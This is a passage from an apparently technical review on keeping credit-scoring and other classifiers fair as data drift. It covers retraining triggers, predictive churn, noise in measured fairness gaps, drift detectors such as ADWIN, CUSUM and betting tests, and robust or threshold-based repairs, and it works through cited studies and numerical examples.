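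In *BM-CL*, Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues (2025) trained a network normally, then trained it further on the same data with a bias correction and a penalty for forgetting the groups it already served well. In one test, the network had to tell whether a celebrity had blond hair. After normal training, it was right about 46.1% of blond men and 99.3% of other men. A correction that showed it more examples from small groups changed these figures to 80.1% and 92.9%. Adding EWC as the penalty raised both slightly, to 82.2% and 93.6%. In a test on bird photographs, adding EWC to the same correction raised accuracy for the best-served group from 94.9% to 99.3% but lowered it for the worst-served group from 85.5% to 78.5%.

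Most of the improvement for blond men came from the correction, and EWC mainly protected the better-off group. This is compatible with the deepfake results, where there was no correction and new data kept arriving. None of the four studies corrected a network for bias and then updated it on later data, so they don't show whether a correction would survive later updates. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023) found that typical continual learning methods can carry bias forward to later tasks and back to earlier ones, so a biased new batch could undo a correction made at launch.

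### When can a developer keep all the data?

Training on all the data avoided most of the harm in the deepfake study. The equalized odds gap by skin tone fell slightly, and the accuracy gap by age fell from 6 points to 2. A few demographic parity gaps grew a little, but those gaps also depend on how common fakes are in each group. A developer who has the resources to keep the old data and train on them therefore has little reason to use plain updating or a continual learning method for this kind of task.

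Privacy rules can make it impossible to replay old data. Ceccon and colleagues note that hospitals often can't use the original patient data when they update a model. Churamani and colleagues point out that replay also needs a lot of storage as the number of groups or datasets grows. *SPARS* (2026) describes replay as unsuitable where memory or privacy limits are strict. EWC and prompts need no stored images, but in the deepfake study EWC forgot nearly as much as plain updating, and SOYO, a prompt method, ended with the largest accuracy gap by skin tone. A hospital that has to delete its old images may also lose the test set it would need to detect such a gap.

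Old data can also stop reflecting current conditions. This is less of a problem for deepfakes, because a face swap from 2019 is still a fake and a fraudster can still use the old software. But if the lender's model still perfectly fits loans made before rents rose, it will misjudge today's applicants. The lender should therefore test an updated model on the next batch of applicants, and count forgetting as a harm only for the kinds of people who still apply and still repay as they used to.

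## What does retraining cost, and what should trigger it?

Refitting a simple credit model takes little computing time, but the lender also needs recent outcomes, records of group membership, staff to clean the data, and a new round of checks before the model goes live. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) adds that deploying a new model generally brings more risk. Retraining too often wastes money and may mean reacting to chance differences between groups, but waiting too long leaves real gaps in place.

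### Late outcomes and unrecorded groups

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives loan defaults as an example of labels that arrive too late for timely monitoring. Suppose the lender waits 12 months before it counts a loan as repaid or defaulted. A model retrained in January 2015 on three years of data then learns from loans made between 2011 and 2013. By December 2015, its newest training records are two years old. If the lender instead counts every loan that hasn't yet defaulted as repaid, recent loans look safer than they are.

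Every comparison between groups also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and data protection law may stop the lender from collecting that information. The lender can then infer group membership from other information, which adds errors. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) compared these errors with sampling error in simulations with samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people. Sampling error was larger in most scenarios, and it probably dominates for groups that make up less than 1% of a sample.

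### New checks and flipped decisions

Rahman and Tabassum point out that if scores change sharply, a lender may have to get risk committees and regulators to sign off on its approval thresholds again. Users also need to know about updates. Davis and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator displays a banner about recent updates so that surgeons expect some predictions to change.

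Some applicants get a different decision from the new model although nothing about them has changed. Researchers call the share of such applicants predictive churn. If the old model is 90% accurate and the new one 91%, churn can be as low as 1%, if the new model makes no new errors, or as high as 19%, if it corrects all the old errors (10%) but makes new ones on other applicants (9%).

Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, measured churn for neural networks on three datasets:

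| Dataset | Trained on half the data, then all | Trained on 95%, then all | Same data, different random training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5.8% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Credit | 5.0% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Mortgages | 4.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

The last column gives the share of people who received conflicting predictions from about equally accurate models. Some of the predictions that flip after retraining therefore do so arbitrarily, and a lender would find these flips hard to explain to applicants. Flips that correct errors are welcome, but *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) found it infeasible to eliminate all the harmful ones, even on small datasets. Fairness gaps don't show churn, because a lender can approve 44% of both groups before and after an update but choose different people.

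### How much of a measured gap is noise?

Suppose 50 people in each group would repay, the lender's true positive rate is 80% in both groups, and it somehow knows who would repay. The standard error of the measured gap is

√[0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 50] = 0.08

A gap of 15 points is then less than two standard errors from zero, and one at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. With 500 people per group, the standard error is 0.025 and a 15-point gap is almost certainly real. The next table shows how often a lender with no real gap would measure one of more than 10 points:

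| People per group who would repay | Standard error | In one month | At least once in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.080 | 21% | 94% |
| 200 | 0.040 | 1.2% | 14% |
| 500 | 0.025 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Real data show the same problem. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) studied a model that predicts people's occupations. With 10,000 records, the test set contained only 41 predicted surgeons. In most samples of that size, one gender had the higher true positive rate, but in some the other did.

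The gap that appears by chance between the highest and lowest measured rates grows as more groups are compared. If ten groups each contain 50 people who would repay, and the lender's true approval rate for such people is 80% in every group, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 17 points on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that sampling error generally distorts summary measures across groups in this way when some groups are small.

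Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace fixed limits on the demographic parity gap with a statistical test that accounts for group size. They also calculate when a group is too small for the test to detect disadvantage. If a lender refuses 90% of all applicants, the test cannot find that it disadvantages a group with fewer than 35 members, even if it refuses all of them.

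In very large samples, by contrast, a gap may be clearly real but too small to matter. With 50,000 people per group who would repay, the standard error is a quarter of a point, so even a 1-point gap is statistically significant. Davis and colleagues note that in clinical models, too, small but statistically significant changes may have no clinical importance.

### Correcting on every small batch

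A lender that corrects its model after every small batch can create the gap it is trying to remove. Suppose there is no real gap, but each month the lender estimates the gap with a standard error of 8 points and moves group B's threshold just enough to cancel the estimate. If the estimate is 9 points in favour of group A by chance, the adjustment creates a real gap of 9 points in favour of group B.

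If the lender does this every month, the real gap averages 6.4 points, whereas it would have been zero without the corrections. The average measured gap also grows, from 6.4 points to 9.0, because each month's measurement now combines new noise with the last correction. The lender may conclude that its population has become less stable and start correcting more often.

Pooling ten batches before each correction reduces the standard error from 8 points to 2.5. Alternatively, the lender could move the threshold only a fifth of the way each month. The real gap would then typically be a third as large as with full corrections, but half of any real gap would remain after three months.

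### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

| Trigger | When the lender retrains | What the trigger requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | On a fixed date | A calendar | Ignores what has happened since the last update |
| Performance | When accuracy or calibration gets worse | Outcomes | Can miss a gap between groups |
| Fairness | When a gap exceeds a limit | Group membership, and outcomes for gaps in error rates | Noisy for small groups |

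A law may also set the dates on which the lender has to audit its model. The veterans' surgical models had performance-triggered updates, made when overall calibration worsened. Whatever the trigger, the lender still has to find out why the numbers changed, because a new model can leave a gap in place, as Cook County's did in the South in 2023.

### How a drift detector works

Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, is a drift detector that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà proposed in 2007. It can track any series of numbers, including a model's errors:

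1. Record a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one, and keep the recent values in a window.
2. When a new value arrives, split the window into an older and a newer part, at every possible point, and compare the error rates of the two parts.
3. If the rates differ by more than a limit at any of these points, raise an alarm and drop the older part.
4. Otherwise keep everything, so that the window grows while the error rate is stable.

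In the simplest version, the limit is

√[ln(4*n* / δ) / (2*m*)]

where *n* is the number of values in the window, δ is the accepted rate of false alarms, and *m* is the size of the older part times the size of the newer part, divided by *n*. With 1,000 loans in each part and δ at 5%, the error rate has to change by 11 points to set off an alarm. With 5,000 in each part, a change of 5 points is enough.

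### Why can an alarm on overall accuracy miss a gap?

Suppose group B makes up a tenth of applicants, and the model's error rate for that group rises from 10% to 30%. The overall error rate rises by only 2 points, which is below both limits. A separate detector for group B also misses the change when it has 100 loans in each part, because its limit is then 31 points. With 500 loans in each part, the limit falls to 15 points and the alarm goes off. The overall detector has 5,000 loans in each part by then and still misses the change.

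In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) tested four other detectors that track errors. They used synthetic loan applications and changed the approval rule for one randomly chosen subgroup. When the subgroup made up 2% of the data, the model's accuracy fell to zero for its members but by only about 2% overall. All four detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up at least 10% of the data, but none was satisfactory when it was much smaller.

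Overall accuracy can also stay the same while errors move from one group to another. If two groups are the same size and the error rate falls from 20% to 15% in one and rises from 20% to 25% in the other, the overall rate remains 20%. In an experiment in *FMMO* (2026), artificial drift in age and race barely affected overall accuracy, but false positive rates rose by 33% for the protected group and 26% for the other.

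*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) found that monitoring each subgroup separately caught more of the drifts that affect small groups. But more detectors mean more false alarms. If 20 independent detectors each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

### Betting against fairness

A lender that tests for a gap every month has the same problem over time. If each monthly test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed a test that the lender can check after every decision without raising this risk. It works like a gambler who bets that the model is unfair:

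1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Choose a stake between −0.5 and 0.5, using only past results. A positive stake is a bet that the model favours group A, and a negative one that it favours group B.
3. Take one new applicant from each group and multiply the wealth by 1 + stake × (decision for A − decision for B), where an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0.
4. Adjust the stake and repeat. Raise an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 20.

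With a stake of 0.25, the wealth grows by 25% when the lender approves the applicant from group A and refuses the one from group B. It shrinks by 25% in the reverse case and stays the same if both get the same decision. If the lender approves both groups equally often, the wealth neither grows nor shrinks on average, whatever the stake. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm level of 100 would limit the false alarm rate to 1%.

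If the approval rates are 44% and 32%, a stake of 0.25 makes the wealth grow by about 1.5% per pair, so it typically reaches 20 after about 200 pairs. With rates of 44% and 38%, reaching 20 takes about 800 pairs even with the best stake. Halving the gap makes the test about four times as long, which matches a bound that Chugg and colleagues prove. The real test takes somewhat longer because the stake must be estimated from the data.

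The test above compares approval rates. To test equal opportunity, the lender would compare them only among people who repay, so it would have to wait for outcomes and deal with the missing labels of refused applicants. Another version of the test ignores gaps below a chosen tolerance. It splits the starting wealth between two bets, one that the first group is favoured by more than the tolerance and one that the second group is. If the tolerance is 5 points and the true gap is 10, detecting the gap takes roughly as long as detecting a 5-point gap without a tolerance.

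The test remains valid when the population changes or the lender retrains the model. If a gap opens later, the expected delay from that point has the same form as before, but this guarantee holds only if the gap persists. A gap that opens and closes within a few months may never set off the alarm.

Chugg and colleagues used credit, census and insurance data to compare their betting test with ordinary tests repeated after each batch. The ordinary tests sometimes raised an alarm sooner, but only with false alarm rates of over 50%. Adjusting for repetition reduced the false alarms but usually made the ordinary tests slower than the betting test. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) takes a related approach and gives a range that contains the gap at every step with high probability.

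### Adding up the excess

A simpler fairness alarm is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Each period, it adds the gap minus a limit to a running total, resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a set level. In the master's thesis *Towards Fair ML*, Kruyt (2023) compared several monitoring methods on 13 synthetic datasets and found CUSUM and two sequential tests the most effective.

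*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied CUSUM to 21 combinations of a corrected model and a dataset under simulated shifts, with a limit of 0.1 on the gap. Nine triggered the alarm within two steps of deployment because the correction had never brought the gap below the limit. Five triggered it seven or eight steps into the shift. The other seven never triggered it, including one whose gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13 but did not stay high enough for long enough. The researchers chose the size of each shift, so these counts show how the alarm behaves, not how often corrections fail.

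A lower alarm level would have caught more of these cases but also caused more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) reports the false alarm rate and detection delay for a CUSUM on equal opportunity gaps in clinical models, and describes this as a first attempt, not a validated tool.

### Rules that count the cost

The alarms described so far don't account for the cost of retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) compares that cost with the cost of keeping an outdated model. Its example is a firm that predicts house prices. If studio apartment prices change but the firm's customers ask only about mansions, retraining gains little.

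Their method uses the old model's errors on similar recent cases to estimate how many more errors it will make on the next batch than it would have made when it was new. The developer states the cost of retraining in the same unit, for example as 150 wrong predictions. The method retrains when the extra errors in one batch pass a threshold, when their running total does, or at a fixed interval. It chooses the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest total cost on past data.

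The table compares the single-batch threshold with retraining after every ADWIN alarm, with results averaged over a range of retraining costs. The last two columns show how much each method's cost exceeded that of the best possible schedule, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Prediction | Retrainings, threshold | Retrainings, ADWIN | Accuracy, threshold | Accuracy, ADWIN | Extra cost, threshold | Extra cost, ADWIN |
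|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.4 | 20.0 | 68% | 72% | 8% | 286% |
| Flight delays | 27.7 | 24.0 | 60% | 62% | 6% | 86% |
| Forest type | 16.6 | 43.2 | 66% | 80% | 26% | 74% |

On these averages, the method was less accurate than drift detectors on all three datasets, and on flight delays it also retrained more often. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis write in their summary that it was more accurate and retrained less often. It was more accurate when the cost of retraining was low, but the averages also include cases in which retraining cost more than accepting the errors.

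Regol and colleagues forecast the error rates of the current model and of models not yet trained, then compare the likely total cost of retraining now with that of waiting. They define α as the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. If retraining costs $40,000, each error costs $400 and the lender makes 1,000 decisions a month, α is $40,000/$400,000, or 0.1.

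Their method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. On electricity prices, it retrained an average of 2.5 times when the retraining cost was low (α = 0.1) and 0.1 times when it was high (α = 0.9). ADWIN retrained once in each case, which was too rarely in the first and too often in the second.

They also give an upper limit on the number of worthwhile retrainings, *T* − √(α / *L*), where *T* is the number of periods and *L* is the most that one more period of training data can change the error rate. This formula can't be right when the cost of retraining, α, is low. Over a single period, retraining once is worthwhile if it reduces the error rate by *L* and α is *L*/2, but the formula gives a limit of about 0.3 retrainings.

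Neither method accounts for fairness. Both count errors across all applicants, so if group B makes up a tenth of them, a rise in its error rate affects the decision to retrain only a tenth as much as the same rise across all applicants.

### Selective updates on 1.35 million loans

Rahman and Tabassum tested a rule that chooses between doing nothing, recalibrating and retraining. Each year it measures how much the features have changed:

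- If the change is small, it does nothing.
- If the change is moderate, it recalibrates, but only if calibration has become poor.
- If the change is large, it retrains, and also recalibrates if calibration or ranking has become poor.

They assumed that a retraining costs 5 units and a recalibration 1.

| Regime, 2010–2018 | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
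| Recalibrated every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrained every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Updated selectively | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

Selective updating cost 73% less than yearly retraining and achieved about 62% of yearly retraining's gain in AUC. But it improved calibration only slightly, and calibration matters to a lender that approves everyone above a fixed score.

The 73% saving depends on the assumed costs. The selective rule's one retraining and two recalibrations account for 7 of its 12 units. The other 5 are probably for the first training, which is also one of the nine trainings in the yearly regime. If a recalibration cost as much as a retraining, the saving would be 56%.

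Rahman and Tabassum also chose the limits for "moderate" and "large" using the same nine years on which they report results, and assumed that every outcome was known on time, so a lender using the rule on new data would probably do somewhat worse. They did not measure fairness, so their results don't show whether yearly retraining would have closed a gap between groups or opened one during the eight years when the model was not retrained.

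### A break-even rule that includes the affected group

A lender can put harm to the worse-off group into the same kind of calculation. An extra update is worth making if its cost is less than

people affected per month × gap × share of the gap the update removes × harm per person × months until the next planned update

The months should start when the new model goes live, not when the lender decides to build it.

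Suppose 50 people in group B who would repay apply each month, and their true positive rate is 10 points below group A's. The lender then refuses 5 people a month whom it would have approved at group A's rate. It expects an extra retraining to remove 60% of the gap, which would help 3 of them. The next planned retraining is nine months away, and the extra one would take two months to build and check, so it would be in use for seven months and help 21 people. If a wrongful refusal costs a person $2,000, for example because they have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, the extra retraining would prevent $42,000 of harm, slightly more than the $40,000 it would cost the lender.

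A lender that counted only its own lost profit, at $1,000 per loan, would put its loss at $21,000 and wait to retrain. It would also wait under the full rule if the next planned retraining were only six months away, because the extra update would then prevent only $24,000 of harm.

The result is uncertain because the measured gap is uncertain. With six months of data, which gives 300 people per group who would repay, a 10-point gap has a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17 points. The corresponding range for the harm prevented is $13,000 to $71,000. The cost of retraining should also include the harm to people the old model approved but the new one would wrongly refuse.

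The rule adds up harm over people, so, like an alarm on overall accuracy, it can overlook harm to a small group. If group B had only 5 applicants a month who would repay, the same 10-point gap would justify spending only $4,200, and the lender would never make an extra update for them. To protect small groups, the lender also needs a limit on the gap itself, regardless of the total harm.

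## Can a model be kept fair without retraining it?

A lender that can't pay for new labels, or can't wait a year for them, can instead prepare the model for change before deployment, or leave the model unchanged and adjust its scores and thresholds afterwards. Some of the methods below do refit the model, but they use old outcomes, so the lender doesn't have to wait for new borrowers to repay or default.

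| Method | Change it addresses | What the lender needs | When the lender fits the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training | Covariate shift | New applicants' features and groups | Once, after seeing those applicants |
| Choosing stable features | Changes shown in a causal graph | A correct graph | Once |
| Guarantee for changed group sizes | A subgroup grows or shrinks | A range for its new size | Once |
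| Resampling | Changed link between group and outcome | The size of the new link | Again, on old records |
| New thresholds | Changed approval rates | New applicants' scores and groups | Not again |

Calegari et al. (2025), in *Introduction to Special Issue on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (Part II)*, write that the published version of *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* divides the field into adaptive and robust approaches. Adaptive methods use data from the new population, and robust methods prepare for it in advance. Only stable features and the guarantee are robust in this sense.

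### Training for the worst case

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each old record by how common its features are now, divided by how common they were in the old data. When group B changes from 75% salaried to 25%, each salaried record gets a weight of 1/3 and each self-employed record a weight of 3. The weighted records have the right mix, but 100 of them carry only about as much information as 43 unweighted ones. If a kind of applicant was very rare in the old data but is common now, a few heavily weighted records can largely determine the model.

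Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, replace the weighting with a game between the model and an imaginary adversary:

1. The lender collects the features and groups of new applicants, whose outcomes it doesn't know.
2. The adversary gives each applicant the chance of repayment that makes the model's predictions look as bad as possible. Its choices must still agree with the averages in the old labelled records.
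3. The model chooses the predictions that do best against this adversary. It pays a penalty if the true positive rates of the two groups differ, judged by the adversary's outcomes.

The model becomes less confident about applicants who were rare in the old data. Before adding the fairness terms, the formula multiplies an applicant's log-odds by the old share of such applicants divided by the new share. For the self-employed in group B, this ratio is 1/3, which lowers a 90% chance of repayment to 68%. A lender with a 70% threshold would then refuse them. The lower confidence can therefore hurt the group the newcomers belong to, and the fairness penalty has to offset that harm.

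The researchers tested the method on four datasets of 452 to 6,167 records, including COMPAS and German credit data. From each they drew an "old" and a "new" population at three strengths of shift, for 12 comparisons in total. The method had the smallest equal opportunity gap in 10 of them, and in four of those its error rate was also as low as the best alternative's. On the German data, a threshold correction set on the old population became less fair as the shift grew.

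A lender would find the task harder than Rezaei and colleagues did, because they created each shift themselves, along the direction in which the records varied most, and then estimated the old and new shares from that direction and one other. Even so, their results on one dataset depended heavily on how accurate these estimates were. The method also can't prepare a model for applicants nobody has seen yet. It is most useful when a lender already knows who is applying, for example in a new region, but has no repayment records for them.

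### Leaving out features that will change

Singh and colleagues, who used a flu simulation to show that a model can stay accurate while becoming unfair, propose a way to choose features before any new data arrive. The developer draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The graph includes a variable for the place or period, with arrows to whatever the developer expects to change.

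The algorithm ranks all possible sets of features by accuracy and takes the best set that meets two conditions. First, among people with the same values for these features, the chance of the outcome must be the same in every place and period. Second, if the fairness criterion is equalized odds, the features must have the same distribution in every place and period among people with the same group and outcome. If no set meets these conditions, the algorithm returns no model. Otherwise, the developer trains a model on the chosen set with an ordinary fairness constraint. For example, if a credit bureau is about to change how it counts late payments, a lender's algorithm would probably drop that feature.

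The researchers tried this on about 24,000 intensive care patients, predicting acute kidney injury and comparing women with men. They removed half of the women from the training data. In the test data, they deleted the results of one blood test for half of the patients, to imitate a hospital that orders it less often. Models that didn't use the blood test predicted better on the altered data than models that did. Adding the fairness constraint then cut the largest violation of equalized odds by 47% and lowered a measure of accuracy for rare outcomes by 0.8%. But the researchers designed the shift themselves and filled in the missing results with the average value, so part of the benefit may come from avoiding that crude substitution.

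For equalized odds, nobody can check the conditions without labels from the new population. The lender has to trust its graph.

### A guarantee that can refuse to give a model

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, by Giguere and colleagues, presents a method called Shifty. The developer first gives the range of sizes they think possible for a subgroup. Shifty then trains a candidate model on one part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper confidence limit for the gap under the least favourable mix within that range. If this limit is within the developer's tolerance, Shifty returns the model. Otherwise it reports "no solution found".

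Suppose the lender expects between 60% and 90% of group B to be salaried. The true positive rate is 90% for salaried applicants and 50% for the self-employed, so group B's rate will lie between 74% and 86%. Group A's rate is 80%, so the gap between the groups is at most 6 points. With test data on 300 people per group who repaid, sampling error adds a margin of nearly 6 points, which raises the upper limit on the gap to about 12. A lender that tolerates a gap of at most 10 points would get no model. With four times the data, the limit would be about 9 points and the same model would pass.

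In *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) reran the original experiments. They confirmed that the method reliably kept its fairness guarantee but could not confirm that it did so without losing accuracy. They also found the original comparison hard to interpret because the competing methods used different optimization techniques.

### Resampling old records to match a new link

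When the link between group and outcome changes, Roh and colleagues adjust the old training data to match the new link, then train with an ordinary fairness method. The lender first takes a small sample of recent outcomes and measures the difference in repayment between the groups. An optimizer then searches for shares of the four combinations of group and label that produce this difference while staying as close as possible to the old shares.

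In the lender's first batch, 60% of group A and 20% of group B repaid. If the difference has since shrunk from 40 points to 20, the shares change like this:

| | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 30% | 25% |
| A, defaulted | 20% | 25% |
| B, repaid | 10% | 15% |
| B, defaulted | 40% | 35% |

The lender draws its training records in the new proportions. Reweighing would remove the whole difference between the groups, but this sampling leaves the 20 points that still exist in the population, which the fairness method handles during training. Almuzaini and colleagues use forecast weights for a similar purpose, but they predict the new shares from past batches instead of measuring them.

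The researchers combined three fairness methods with each way of preparing the data. The test populations had a weaker link between group and outcome than the training data. The table gives the range of demographic parity disparities, measured against the overall approval rate:

| Preparation of the data | Synthetic data | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032–0.048 | 0.038–0.054 |
| Reweighing | 0.055–0.087 | 0.068–0.094 |
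| Resampling to the new link | 0.003–0.034 | 0.027–0.045 |

Adding reweighing to a fairness method made the disparity larger than using the fairness method alone, probably because the two together corrected too much.

In these tests, the researchers gave the method the exact new link. In a more realistic test, they trained on the Adult data from the 1990s and tested on census records from the 2010s. They used 1,000 of the new records to estimate the difference between men and women, and got 14.0 points when the true difference was 14.7. Estimates from 1,000 records have a standard error of about 3 points, so they were a little lucky to get this close. But the method can still work with larger errors. In a simulation where the link had weakened to 60% of its old strength, resampling still improved fairness as long as the researchers assumed a figure above 30%.

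### Too cautious, or ready for the wrong change?

A robust model gives up some accuracy from its first day to guard against a change that may never come. In the flu simulation, the model that ignored body temperature stayed fair when the shift was small, but it was more cautious than necessary. A robust model can also cost more than retraining. If a lender makes 1,000 decisions a month, loses $400 on each error, and uses a robust model that is 3 percentage points less accurate, it loses an extra $12,000 a month. That is $48,000 over four months, so retraining every four months for $40,000 would be cheaper.

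A robust model may also protect against a different change from the one that happens. A guarantee that covers changes in the number of self-employed applicants doesn't cover a rise in rents. The lender can't work out how much protection the model needs by measuring the drift, because Deho and colleagues found that the size of a drift did not predict how much it harmed fairness.

Roh and colleagues answer that some assumption is unavoidable. If the new population can differ from the old one in every respect, old records contain no information about it, so a developer can only choose which assumption to make. Their answer seems right to the extent that the developer has a reason for the choice. A lender has such a reason if it knows that a credit bureau is changing its formula, but not if it only expects the data to change in some way.

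Researchers have also tried to cover more kinds of shift at once. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously*, train a model that splits each record into its content, its style and the traits linked to a sensitive attribute. They recombine these parts to generate artificial populations and train the classifier to be fair on all of them. For example, the same cooking scene can appear as a photograph or a painting, with a man or a woman in it. The method beat its competitors on four benchmarks without using data from the test population. But it needs labelled data from several different populations, and it assumes that content and sensitive traits keep the same meaning everywhere.

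Such breadth is still unusual. Of the 20 earlier works that Zhao and colleagues list, 15 deal with only one kind of shift. In 2024, *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* called fairness under distribution shift an emerging field.

### Resetting the thresholds

Asiaee and Aryan, who proved that prevalence shift breaks demographic parity but not equalized odds, also propose a three-step repair that leaves the model unchanged and needs no new labels.

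**Estimate each group's new prevalence.** The lender knows the new approval rate and the true and false positive rates from its old data. Under pure prevalence shift those two rates haven't changed, so

new prevalence = (new approval rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If group B's approval rate has risen to 56%, its estimated prevalence is (0.56 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6. With 500 new applicants, this estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

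**Correct the probabilities.** The correction multiplies the odds of repayment for everyone in the group by the same factor:

factor = [new prevalence / (1 − new prevalence)] / [old prevalence / (1 − old prevalence)]

For a rise from 40% to 60%, the factor is 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25, and a score of 0.7 becomes 0.84. With the threshold still at 0.7, the lender would approve everyone in group B whose old score was above 0.51, so this step alone would make demographic parity worse.

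The lender can reset the thresholds. It picks one approval rate for all groups and finds the threshold that produces that rate in each group. It repeats this for a range of approval rates and keeps the rate with the fewest expected errors, which it can calculate from the new prevalences and the old error rates.

In a test on synthetic data, the prevalences changed from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. The equalized odds figure is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

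| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| New thresholds only | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| All three steps | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |

Almost the entire gain came from the thresholds, because the correction doesn't change the order of people within a group. For a given approval rate, the lender approves the same people with or without it. The correction matters only for choosing the rate. A lender that wants demographic parity and already has a target approval rate can therefore skip the first two steps and set the thresholds by counting approvals. This achieves parity under any kind of shift, although it may approve the wrong people.

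When Asiaee and Aryan set the prevalences in the Adult data to 15% and 40%, the method reduced the gap from 0.189 to 0.013, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. With prevalences of 20% and 25%, the gap fell from 0.149 to 0.004, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. On the synthetic data, the gap fell below 0.05 once the method had about 500 unlabelled applicants per group.

All of these tests used shifts that fit the method's assumption, but the shift in the lender's earlier example, where group B became mostly self-employed, does not. Group B's approval rate fell to 36%, while its prevalence stayed at 40%. The method's first step would estimate the prevalence at 27%, and its second step would lower a correct score of 0.8 to 0.69, below the threshold.

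### What does the repair cost?

Group B now has a prevalence of 0.6 and an approval rate of 0.56, while group A is still at 0.44. To restore parity, the lender raises group B's threshold until the true positive rate is 0.66 and the false positive rate 0.11:

0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.44

Both groups again have a 44% approval rate. But group A's true positive rate is still 0.8, so the repair has created a 14-point equal opportunity gap where there was none. For every 100 applicants in group B, the lender now refuses about 8 more people who would have repaid and about 4 more who would have defaulted. The gap in predictive value also grows from 13 points to 17, because 90% of the approved members of group B repay, compared with 73% in group A.

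The lender could instead relax the threshold for group A. Suppose this raises group A's true positive rate to 0.9 and its false positive rate to 0.33, for an approval rate of 56%. Nobody loses a loan. For every 100 people in group A, about 4 more get a loan and repay it, but about 8 more get one and default. The equal opportunity gap is then 10 points, and the gap in false positive rates is 13 points.

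In this example, group B became better at repaying loans, but the repair reduced the number of loans it received. A lender whose standard is equal opportunity should keep its thresholds unchanged after a pure prevalence shift. The repair makes sense only if the lender has a reason, such as a legal duty, to want equal approval rates even when the groups' repayment rates differ.

### Recalibrating each group

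Group-wise recalibration adjusts each group's predicted probabilities separately. In the earlier example, the patients' true risk was 10% for men and 6% for women, but recalibrating everyone together gave 9.6% for both. Recalibrating each group separately gives 10% and 6%.

The second step of the threshold repair is one version of this. It needs no labels but works only for prevalence shift. A developer with new outcomes can fit one or two numbers per group, whatever the cause of the shift. This takes far fewer labels than training a new model, but small groups can still have too few. With outcomes for 100 of these women, the estimated rate has a standard error of 2.4 points, not much less than the 3.6-point error the developer wants to remove.

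Correct probabilities don't guarantee equal error rates. If a hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk above 8.8%, recalibration moves all of these women below the threshold, including the 6% who will fall ill. A given score now corresponds to the same risk for women and men, but the hospital flags fewer of the women who need help.

### Can the lender use people's groups at all?

Recalibrating each group, setting group-specific thresholds and using the worst-case method of Rezaei and colleagues all let an applicant's group affect the decision. Singh and colleagues explicitly assume that the law permits this. Resampling needs people's groups only for training.

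A lender that isn't allowed to treat the groups differently can't get the same result with one threshold. If the score works equally well in both groups, applying group B's stricter threshold to everyone would lower group A's approval rate to 33%. The gap would shrink from 12 points to 11, and both groups would get fewer loans.

Yang and Meliou (2023), in *Non-Invasive Fairness in Learning through the Lens of Data Drift*, add that records of group membership are often unreliable, especially for minorities, because people have reasons to withhold the information. Their method trains a separate model for each group and finds the range of features typical of that group's records. It then uses the model whose training data a new applicant most resembles, without needing to know the applicant's group. Someone whose finances look like those of the other group gets that group's model, which may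 well suit them better. The method works poorly when one group has few records or nearly all of its labels are the same, so they propose a single model with weighted records for those cases. Choosing a model by resemblance to a group may also come close to using the group itself, so the lender would need legal advice before relying on it.

Other methods work with less information. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* covers cases where group membership is missing, known only for some people, or private. When some people's groups are known, methods can use that information to enforce fairness for the rest. But a lender that doesn't know anyone's group can't set group thresholds.

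### When are new labels and a refit the only remedy?

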